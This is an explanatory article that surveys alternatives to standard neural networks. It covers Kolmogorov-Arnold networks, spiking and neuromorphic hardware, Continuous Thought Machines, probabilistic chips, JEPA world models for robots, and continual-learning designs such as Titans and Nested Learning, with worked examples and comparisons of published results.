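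The difference comes largely from the neuron's branches, which process signals according to where and when they arrive. A network with a single hidden layer could imitate the simulated neuron once the team removed one type of receptor from it.

This result matters for simulating a brain in detail, but it doesn't show that the brain uses all this complexity to think, or that artificial networks need more complex units. A network can perform the same computation with a larger number of simple units, as the imitation did. Human intelligence may also depend more on wiring than on individual neurons. Ion channels are the pores that carry a neuron's electrical signals. Wack (2026) argues that human neurons have fewer of them than predicted by a rule that holds for nine other mammals, and that this frees energy for long-range connections.

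### Learned curves on the connections

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, replace each weight with a curve and do without a fixed function such as max(0, z). Output j of a layer is

yⱼ = the sum of φⱼᵢ(xᵢ) over all inputs i

where training sets the shape of every curve φⱼᵢ. To multiply two positive numbers, for example, a KAN can learn a logarithm on each incoming connection and an exponential on the outgoing one. With inputs of 2 and 3, the unit adds 0.69 and 1.10 to get 1.79, and the exponential turns this into 6. A network of rectified units can only approximate the product with many straight pieces.

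KANs are named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved in the 1950s that addition and continuous functions of one input are enough to build any continuous function of several inputs. The one-input functions in their theorem can be too jagged to learn, so KANs use smooth curves and more layers.

Each curve is usually a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces. With G pieces of degree K, a layer has

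d_in × d_out × (G + K + 3) + d_out

parameters, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, give this formula and a similar one for computation. With five cubic pieces, each connection has 11 parameters instead of one and takes about 260 FLOPs instead of two. A KAN therefore has to succeed with far fewer connections.

The team that introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) in 2024 reported that small KANs matched or beat much larger ordinary networks at fitting formulas and solving physics equations. Their error also fell faster as they grew. In theory, with cubic splines, it falls as the inverse fourth power of the number of parameters. That exponent would be far better than any language model's, but it applies only to smooth functions that fit the network's structure. The team also argued that people could read the learned curves.

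Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same computation. The ordinary networks did better on six of eight tabular datasets and all eight image datasets. KANs fitted seven of eight formulas better at equal parameters, but the two were about even at equal computation. Ordinary networks with splines in place of max(0, z) fitted the formulas at least as well as KANs, so the advantage came from the splines, not from putting a separate curve on every connection.

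Yu and colleagues also tested a claim that KANs forget less when they learn tasks in sequence. They trained networks with 400,000 parameters on handwritten digits in three stages. At the end, the KAN recognized 95% of the last group of digits and none of the first two groups. The ordinary network recognized 74% of the first group, 65% of the second and 88% of the last.

Later comparisons disagree, partly because the tasks differ. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate on nine of 12 tabular datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the ordinary network was slightly but consistently better, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. Tuning also affects the results. On the physics problem in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), a KAN clearly beat an ordinary network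 with default settings. Tuning the ordinary network removed most of the gap, and the winner then depended on whether the researchers measured training in passes through the data or in seconds.

The best evidence for language comes from *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026). They replaced the perceptron step of small transformers with several kinds of KAN and trained them on about 10 million words. The main designs all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%, averaged over ten training runs each, on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. A larger KAN model, with 286 million parameters, did worse than its ordinary counterpart.

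Alves and Vicente could plot all 884,736 curves in one of their models, which supports part of the claim about readability. But the curves were easy to summarize mainly because the splines were coarse. Simple formulas closely matched 93% of the most active curves when each curve had two pieces, but only 13% when each had ten, although the model predicted text about equally well in both cases.

### Units that send spikes

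A spiking network comes closer to how neurons communicate. Its standard unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps a voltage v that fades over time:

v ← λv + the sum of the weights of the inputs that just spiked

The number λ is the share of the voltage v that remains after each step. If v reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets. Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and each input spike adds 0.6. Three spikes in a row raise the voltage to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the unit fires. If the same spikes arrive every second step, the voltage never gets above 0.8, and the unit stays silent. The unit therefore responds to timing as well as to the total input.

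Spikes can save energy in two ways. A spike is either present or absent, so the hardware adds a weight instead of multiplying it. Where there is no spike, suitable hardware can skip the work, including fetching the weight. If 100 of 1,000 inputs spike, the unit needs 100 additions instead of 1,000 multiplications and additions. But a single spike carries little information. If the network takes eight steps to convey what an ordinary unit sends as one number, the unit needs 800 additions, which removes most of the saving.

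Training is difficult because a spike, like the output of Rosenblatt's threshold, is a jump that gives gradient descent no direction. The usual solution is to keep the jump when computing the output but treat it as a smooth slope when computing derivatives. Another problem is that the voltage at each step depends on whether the unit fired and reset in the step before, so a graphics processor can't compute all the steps in parallel.

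Builders of large spiking language models therefore avoid most of this during training. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models with up to 76 billion parameters, trained on non-NVIDIA chips. The models turn each unit's output into a whole number, which spiking hardware could send as a series of spikes. In *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), Pan, Zhuang and colleagues made a 5-billion-parameter successor by converting Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and training it further on 14 billion tokens. The table compares the two models' percentage scores before training as reasoning models.

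| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 62.1 | 65.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| RULER (finding information in 32,000-token texts) | 62.3 | 50.9 |

Coding the signals for spikes lowered average accuracy by another 0.7%. The gap was larger in hard mathematics, where the reasoning version solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77% for Qwen3's. Further training with a different method raised the 33% to 47%.

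Pan and colleagues estimated the energy saving by simulation. They designed a circuit that multiplies matrices with spikes, simulated its logic gates, and found that it would use 46.5% to 48.1% less power than a similar circuit for ordinary 8-bit numbers. Each number becomes seven possible spikes, of which about 36% occur, so about 2.5 additions replace each multiplication. For their earlier model, they cite a more than 40-fold reduction, but that figure is theoretical and is relative to 16-bit multiplication. The 8-bit baseline is fairer because an ordinary chip can also save energy by switching to 8-bit numbers. In tests on ordinary H100s, the new model also began answering a four-million-token prompt ten times as fast as Qwen3-4B. This speedup comes from attention that needs less computation, rather than from spikes.

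*BiSpikCLM* (2026) stays closer to biology, using only binary spikes and no matrix multiplication. It reports 41.33% accuracy with 5.88% of the energy. Like SpikingBrain2.0, the model learned from an ordinary transformer. Spiking language models so far show that spikes can preserve much of what an ordinary network has learned, which is easier than learning it from scratch.

### Neurons with their own history

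The Continuous Thought Machine, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses timing without spikes. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, describe a network that runs for a number of internal steps, or ticks, even when its input is a still picture. At each tick:

1. A shared network mixes the neurons' latest outputs with information from the input and sends each neuron a new signal.
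2. Each neuron keeps its most recent signals, typically the last 10 to 100, and passes them through a small network of its own to produce an output.
3. For selected pairs of neurons, the model multiplies the two outputs at every tick so far and adds up the products. The sum measures how closely the pair is synchronized.
4. The model uses these sums, instead of the neurons' current outputs, to make its prediction and to choose which part of the input to look at next.

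Suppose neurons A and B both produce 1, −1, 1, −1 over four ticks, while C produces 1, 1, −1, −1. All three output −1 at the last tick. But multiplying two neurons' outputs at each tick and adding the products gives 4 for A and B and 0 for A and C, so synchronization preserves information about earlier outputs. The full model can also learn to give older ticks less weight.

Darlow and colleagues tested the design on photographs, mazes, sorting, parity, questions about handwritten digits, and simple reinforcement-learning tasks. On ImageNet it scored 72.47%, using an ordinary 152-layer network, ResNet-152, to extract features from the pictures. A standard ResNet-152 alone reaches about 78%. The researchers say they weren't trying to set a record and did little tuning. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and it could stop early on easy pictures.

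It is less clear how much of this depends on timing. The machine is also a looped network that reuses the same parameters for up to 50 ticks, and looping alone can help with mazes and parity. On ImageNet, only three of 8,196 neuron pairs learned to discount older ticks meaningfully, and in mazes about 3% did. Each neuron's private network adds parameters, and the ticks have to run in order. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) builds on the design, but nobody has shown that it works for a large language model.

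### Chips with memory beside computation

Fetching parameters from separate memory takes energy as well as time. *The Dimensionality Gap* cites an estimate of 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch 64 bits, or 160 for a 16-bit weight. Multiplying by that weight and adding the result takes an H100 about 1.4 picojoules at full speed. Data centers spend less fetching energy per token by using each weight for many users' tokens at once. A robot or a phone serves one user and can't do this, so it has more to gain from storing weights next to the circuits that use them.

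Intel's research chip Loihi does this for spiking networks. Each core stores the weights of its own units and works only when spikes arrive, without a central clock. Chips that imitate the nervous system in this way are called neuromorphic. The first Loihi used about 24 picojoules per synaptic operation, according to Intel, far more than an H100 needs for one multiplication and addition. Loihi is an older chip, but the comparison shows that its energy savings have to come from skipping operations and fetching data over shorter distances.

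In 2024 Intel said that Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, could exceed 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. An H100's maximum is about 2.8 trillion. But Intel's test network had only a tenth of the usual connections, and about a tenth of its units were active at a time, so most of the operations could be skipped. An ordinary language model has far fewer operations that can be skipped.

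IBM's NorthPole also puts memory beside computation but uses ordinary numbers instead of spikes. In 2024 IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 of these chips and measured 73 times the energy efficiency of the graphics processor that came closest in speed. IBM did the test itself, and the comparison favors NorthPole because a graphics processor wastes energy when it answers a few users as fast as possible. Fitting large models is the harder problem because each chip holds about 0.22 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of parameters would take more than 6,000 chips.

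### Chips that compute with noise

Ordinary chips use enough voltage to keep random electrical noise from changing a 0 into a 1. The American company Extropic uses the noise instead. Its Z1 chip consists of probabilistic bits, which flip between 0 and 1 at random. The signals from neighbouring bits set the chance that a bit is 1:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−input))

The bit is 1 half the time when its input is 0, and about 88% of the time when its input is 2. Connected bits behave like a Hopfield network with noise, tending towards low-energy states without getting stuck in one. This suits tasks that need random samples. The chip has to average many readings to get an ordinary number. For a bit that is 1 half the time, 100 independent readings give a typical error of 0.05, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes 2,500 readings.

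Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents transformer-like models for the Z1 chip and claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of graphics processors. This figure is the company's estimate for generating text, compared with an H100, not a measurement of a complete system. Each bit on the Z1 has only 16 adjustable connections, so the models are very sparse, with four inputs per unit in each layer. They use 4-bit weights. Reprogrammable digital chips do the steps that the Z1 can't.

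Extropic calls the work preliminary and has released the weights of one of the larger models, so others can check how well it predicts text. The quality of its predictions matters as much as the energy estimate, because a hundredfold saving per token is much less useful if a small dense transformer on an ordinary chip predicts equally well.

### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea in AI can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Even for layered networks, suitable chips took decades to arrive. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats in unlabelled pictures. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

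Those processors now suit ordinary layers best. An H100 reaches its 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second only when it multiplies large matrices, and its general-purpose circuits reach about 6.7 × 10¹³. A network that calculates a separate curve for every connection can therefore take up to 15 times as long for the same number of FLOPs. Better programs help, and *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports a version of such a network that looks up stored values and needs up to six times fewer FLOPs than ordinary networks to fit some functions equally well. But ordinary layers also benefit from years of work on software, step sizes and starting weights. Pan and colleagues note that neuromorphic chips are still not widely available, and they built a separate version of their model for graphics processors.

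One reply is that a much better design should win anyway. The industry spends so much on hardware that even a modest saving could pay for a new chip, and NVIDIA has already added circuits for 8-bit numbers because AI developers wanted them. Mixtures of experts also fit graphics processors poorly at first, but developers adopted them because the savings were large, and rewrote their software to suit.

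This reply is strong against KANs, because anyone can compare prediction error at equal parameters on an ordinary chip, even if the network runs slowly. In small language models, that comparison has shown no consistent gain for KANs. The reply is weaker against spiking and probabilistic designs, whose main promise is lower energy use. Nobody can measure that without the chip, and few investors will pay for a large chip before seeing the measurement. Smaller devices offer a way around this problem, since a hearing aid or a drone needs only a small model and has little power to spare. To displace graphics processors in data centers, a maker would have to run a model that people want to use and compare the whole system's energy per answer with that of a graphics processor serving many users at once.

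## Predicting in an internal representation and learning after training

A language model learns by predicting words, and its parameters stop changing when training ends. Some researchers propose keeping its layers but changing what it predicts or when it learns. Yann LeCun wants networks to predict an internal description of what comes next, rather than words or pixels. Researchers at Google have built networks that keep adjusting some of their parameters while people use them.

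### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

Video is full of detail that nobody could predict. Suppose a fluttering leaf makes a pixel black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The guess with the lowest squared error is grey, 0.5, and its average error stays at 0.25 however long training lasts. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, lets the network leave such details out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, apply it to video in five steps:

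1. They cut a clip y into small patches and hide some of them, which leaves the partial clip x.
2. An encoder E turns x into a set of vectors.
3. A second encoder Ē turns the full clip y into vectors.
4. A predictor P receives E(x) and the positions m of the hidden patches, and predicts the vectors for those patches.
5. The loss is the total absolute difference between the predicted vectors and the ones from Ē:

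L = |P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)|

The model never turns the vectors back into pixels, so the encoder can keep the predictable path of a moving ball and leave out the leaf.

The representation can also drop all information about the input, which researchers call collapse. Suppose the visible part is the number 2, the hidden part is 3, both encoders multiply by the same weight w, and the predictor outputs its input unchanged. The loss is |2w − 3w|, or |w|, so gradient descent shrinks w to zero. Every input then has the encoding 0, and the predictions are perfect but useless.

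V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by making Ē a slow-moving average of E's past weights and sending no derivatives through it. If Ē's weight stays at 1 in the example, the loss becomes |2w − 3|, which is lowest at w = 1.5 instead of 0. But Ē later follows E, and *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) points out that no mathematical guarantee rules out collapse. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), the other standard method is an extra loss called VCReg, which penalizes encodings that vary too little or repeat one another.

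*LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a newer penalty, SIGReg, which projects a batch of encodings onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve with a variance of 1. A constant encoding has no variance in any direction, so the penalty is large. Kuhn and colleagues used SIGReg to train a video encoder without a predictor or a second encoder. The encoder learned to give cropped views of a clip the same encoding as the whole clip, with 95% of the patches discarded. The encoder matched or beat V-JEPA 2 on the same data with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation, at sizes up to about 300 million parameters.

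The theory behind SIGReg is less settled than its results. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that the encodings don't reach the intended bell-shaped distribution in practice. It also argues that the target is too strict, because it requires a vector's length to be independent of its direction. The paper's looser penalty reached the same accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

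### Planning with a world model

A network trained to fill in hidden patches hasn't learned what a robot's movements would change. Assran and colleagues therefore froze their encoder, which has up to 1 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of internet video. They then trained a 300-million-parameter network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. V-JEPA 2-AC is a world model because it predicts the encoding of the next camera image from the current image, the position of the robot's hand and the robot's next movement.

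To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal. The system encodes it and searches for movements that lead to a similar encoding:

1. It draws 800 random movements from a bell curve and predicts the encoding that would follow each one.
2. It keeps the movements whose predicted encodings are closest to the goal's.
3. It centres the bell curve on those movements, narrows it and draws again, for ten rounds.
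4. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

If the hand had to move 10 centimetres and the first draws were −3, 2, 7 and 12, then 7 and 12 would score best under an accurate model, and the next draws would centre on their average, 9.5. The robot doesn't need training for each particular task, because only the goal picture changes.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

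| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

They also planned with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video. In their tests, it never picked up and placed an object, and it took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many possible movements, so each of its predictions was about 150 times as fast. Part of that difference comes from Cosmos's larger size of 7 billion parameters.

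The robot had substantial help from people. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten choices per step, there are 100,000 five-step plans.

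### Larger models for robots

Better encoders have since improved the results. V-JEPA 2.1 computes the loss on visible patches as well as hidden ones, and at several layers of the encoder, as TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) explains. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised grasping success by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC. At Apple, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the target encoder to predict pixels, then froze it. A robot world model succeeded 89% of the time with their encoder, compared with 66% with V-JEPA 2's. Pixel prediction can therefore be a useful first stage for a network that later predicts encodings.

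The largest test so far comes from Meta. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, using V-JEPA 2.1 as a frozen encoder. The table compares the success rates of the two largest predictors with those of two robot models that follow written instructions.

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
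|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

RoboJEPA had only a picture of the final state, so its 27% isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% and 80%. Zholus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the text models is also loose. They suspect that π₀.₅ failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data.

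The results improved predictably with computation. Zholus and colleagues fitted curves to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to forecast the prediction errors of the larger ones. The most accurate curve was

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is training computation, E is the floor, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Unlike an ordinary power law, it has an exponent that changes as C grows. On real-robot video, its forecasts were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

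As with language models, the estimated floor depends on which curve is fitted. The more accurate curve gives a floor of 0.218, with the largest run only about 0.005 above it. The ordinary power law gives 0.182, which leaves about 0.037 to gain. Zholus and colleagues trust the first curve and conclude that their models are close to saturation with the present data and training method. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the floor, so changing the method may now help more than increasing their size.

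RoboJEPA's largest run used 9.5 × 10²² FLOPs, about a ten-thousandth of Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Joint-embedding prediction is therefore untested at the scale of leading language models. RoboJEPA also hasn't matched small children in physical skill, even though its robot video runs for about as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

### AMI Labs

LeCun is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which he founded to develop such models. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. FutureSearch (2026) reports that by mid-November it had announced no product and expected to have nothing to sell for about five years. LeCun calls language models a dead end, but the company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes them and world models as "complementary".

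AMI's most substantial published result, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), addresses long-term planning. It stacks several world models, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top model plans a coarse route to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the model below, and the bottom model chooses the movements.

Each level also learns its own encoding. In a simulated maze, the higher levels kept a four-legged robot's position but dropped the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. Planning with three levels took less computation than with one, and success in the maze rose from 18% to 73%. A competing hierarchy with the same encoding at every level achieved little more than half that rate, so the separate encodings contributed to the improvement along with the longer steps.

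Adding levels didn't always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and a model with three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the training episodes were too short to provide enough long sequences to learn from. In the manipulation tasks, the higher levels discarded little detail. These are small models in simulated worlds, and the tests with real-robot video compared planned movements with recorded ones but did not control a robot.

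French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also counts RoboJEPA among AMI's advances, but researchers at Meta and in university labs did the work on it. One of RoboJEPA's senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has since joined AMI.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero went further on October 29, claiming that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times as large. Even if they are right, the language model can also answer questions and write programs. To show that the small model is the better foundation, AMI would have to build a system that uses the small model's picture of the world to do these tasks.

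### World models inside ordinary models

Defenders of ordinary training reply that a network has to model the world to predict words or video frames well. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of games of Othello, written only as lists of moves. A small classifier could recover the position of the discs from the transformer's internal vectors. When they edited the vectors to change a disc, the transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The network had learned a model of the board and used it to predict moves.

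The best-known evidence on the other side is a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave good routes but did badly when they had to detour, as 蒋 (2026) recounts in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Models trained on random routes coped better, which suggests that the narrow choice of training routes, rather than next-token prediction itself, caused part of the problem.

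Neither study used a leading language model. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to such models, because Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan. The rules it worked out were, for practical purposes, a world model, although Astra wrote part of it down as text. The games were small and had exact rules, so predicting them was much easier than predicting how a towel will fold.

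The evidence on video models is also mixed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites experiments in which training a network to predict rather than reconstruct made its encodings useful for choosing actions. The survey treats this as support for JEPA, but a video generator that predicts future frames also learns by predicting. Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026) reports that no model scored above 52% on What-If World, a test of cause and effect. It also reports that eight robot controllers' results in a simulation by the video company Runway had a 0.95 correlation with their results on real robots. That would make the simulation useful for ranking controllers, though eight is a small sample and a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right.

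Much of this dispute comes from the term "world model". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, complains that it has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what a world model should model. Mapping a board, forecasting pixels and planning a robot hand's movements are different abilities, and a network can have one without the others.

### Why updating a network erases earlier learning

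An ordinary network's parameters stay fixed during use partly because changing them can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights at 1 correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). If a developer then trains it only on a new input, (1, 0), whose correct output is 3, w₁ rises to 3 and w₂ stays at 1 because the second input is zero. The network now outputs 3 for (1, 0) as intended, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

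*Nested Learning* (2025) describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size must discard some information to make room for more. Limited size can't be the whole explanation, because in the example the weights 3 and −1 fit both cases. Training missed this solution because the new loss didn't include the old example. Mixing old examples into the new training solves this problem, as long as the developer still has them.

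### Titans and Nested Learning

Google's *Titans* (2025) combines three parts: attention over a limited stretch of recent text, a small perceptron network that serves as long-term memory, and a set of fixed vectors that hold knowledge about the task. Only the memory network's parameters change during use.

For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, as attention does. The loss ℓ is the squared difference between v and what the memory M returns for k. A large gradient means that the token was surprising, and the memory changes more:

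Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ sets the step size, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how much the memory fades. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 1. The gradient is −2, so with θ = 0.25 the memory rises to 0.5. If the next token is unsurprising and η is 0.5, the memory still rises by 0.25. So a surprising event can also make the model remember what follows it.

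The delta rule in fixed-size memory layers is a similar step for a memory made of one table. Titans uses a deeper network, which can store more complicated relations. It was tested on language, common-sense questions, finding facts in long texts, forecasting and DNA, with models of up to 760 million parameters and texts of over 2 million tokens. Unless a developer saves the changed memory, Titans starts the next text from its original parameters and loses what it learned from the previous one.

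*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the Titans results were hard to reproduce because Google published no code and left several design choices unclear. In the paper's independent version, the memory improved on attention alone, but the complete model didn't always beat established designs.

*Nested Learning* extends the idea to several update speeds. Its Continuum Memory System is a series of perceptron blocks, each of which adds up its gradients over a set number of tokens before it updates its weights. For example, three blocks might update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. The fastest block follows the current passage, while the slowest preserves older material for longer.

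The paper's Hope model combines this system with a version of Titans that learns to modify its own update rule. It did better than earlier designs at learning tasks in sequence and using long texts, and remained competitive on ordinary language tests. The largest version had about 1.3 billion parameters, and neither Titans nor Hope has published results at the scale of leading models. Slower changes only delay forgetting, because the slow block can still lose what it learned earlier if it keeps learning from new text alone.

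### Long texts, notes and retraining

Companies mostly use simpler methods to give models new information, and all of them already work with leading models.

| Method | What changes | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model reads | At every step | Memory and computation grow with the text |
| Stored notes | A file outside the model | Whenever the model writes | Notes omit details and convey skills poorly |
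| Periodic retraining | The main parameters | Between releases | The model learns nothing in the meantime |

An employee who reads and hears 50,000 words a day would take in about 11 million words in a working year, over five times the 2 million tokens in the longest Titans tests. At Kimi K3's 27 kilobytes per token, the stored keys and values would take up about 300 gigabytes. Notes would take up almost no space, and people can read and correct them, unlike changed parameters. But the model has to select what to write down before it is clear what will matter.

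Retraining on the same record would take little computation. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 11 million tokens take about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or less than five hours on one H100. The steps after retraining are more expensive, because the developer has to check that each updated model still works and is safe, and a server can't process different customers' requests together as efficiently if each customer has a different set of parameters. Sharing one update among all customers avoids separate sets of parameters but mixes what the model learned from one customer into everyone's model. Titans and Hope would face the same problems if their changes became permanent.

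World models have one advantage here, because their predictions can be checked without human labels. A robot that predicts the next camera image sees the real one a moment later, and the difference between the two serves as a loss. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a November result by Ying Wang, Oumayma Bounou, LeCun and Mengye Ren that uses this kind of mismatch to adjust a world model during planning, for example when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. Such corrections help with the current task, but a robot that works for years would also have to decide which ones to keep.
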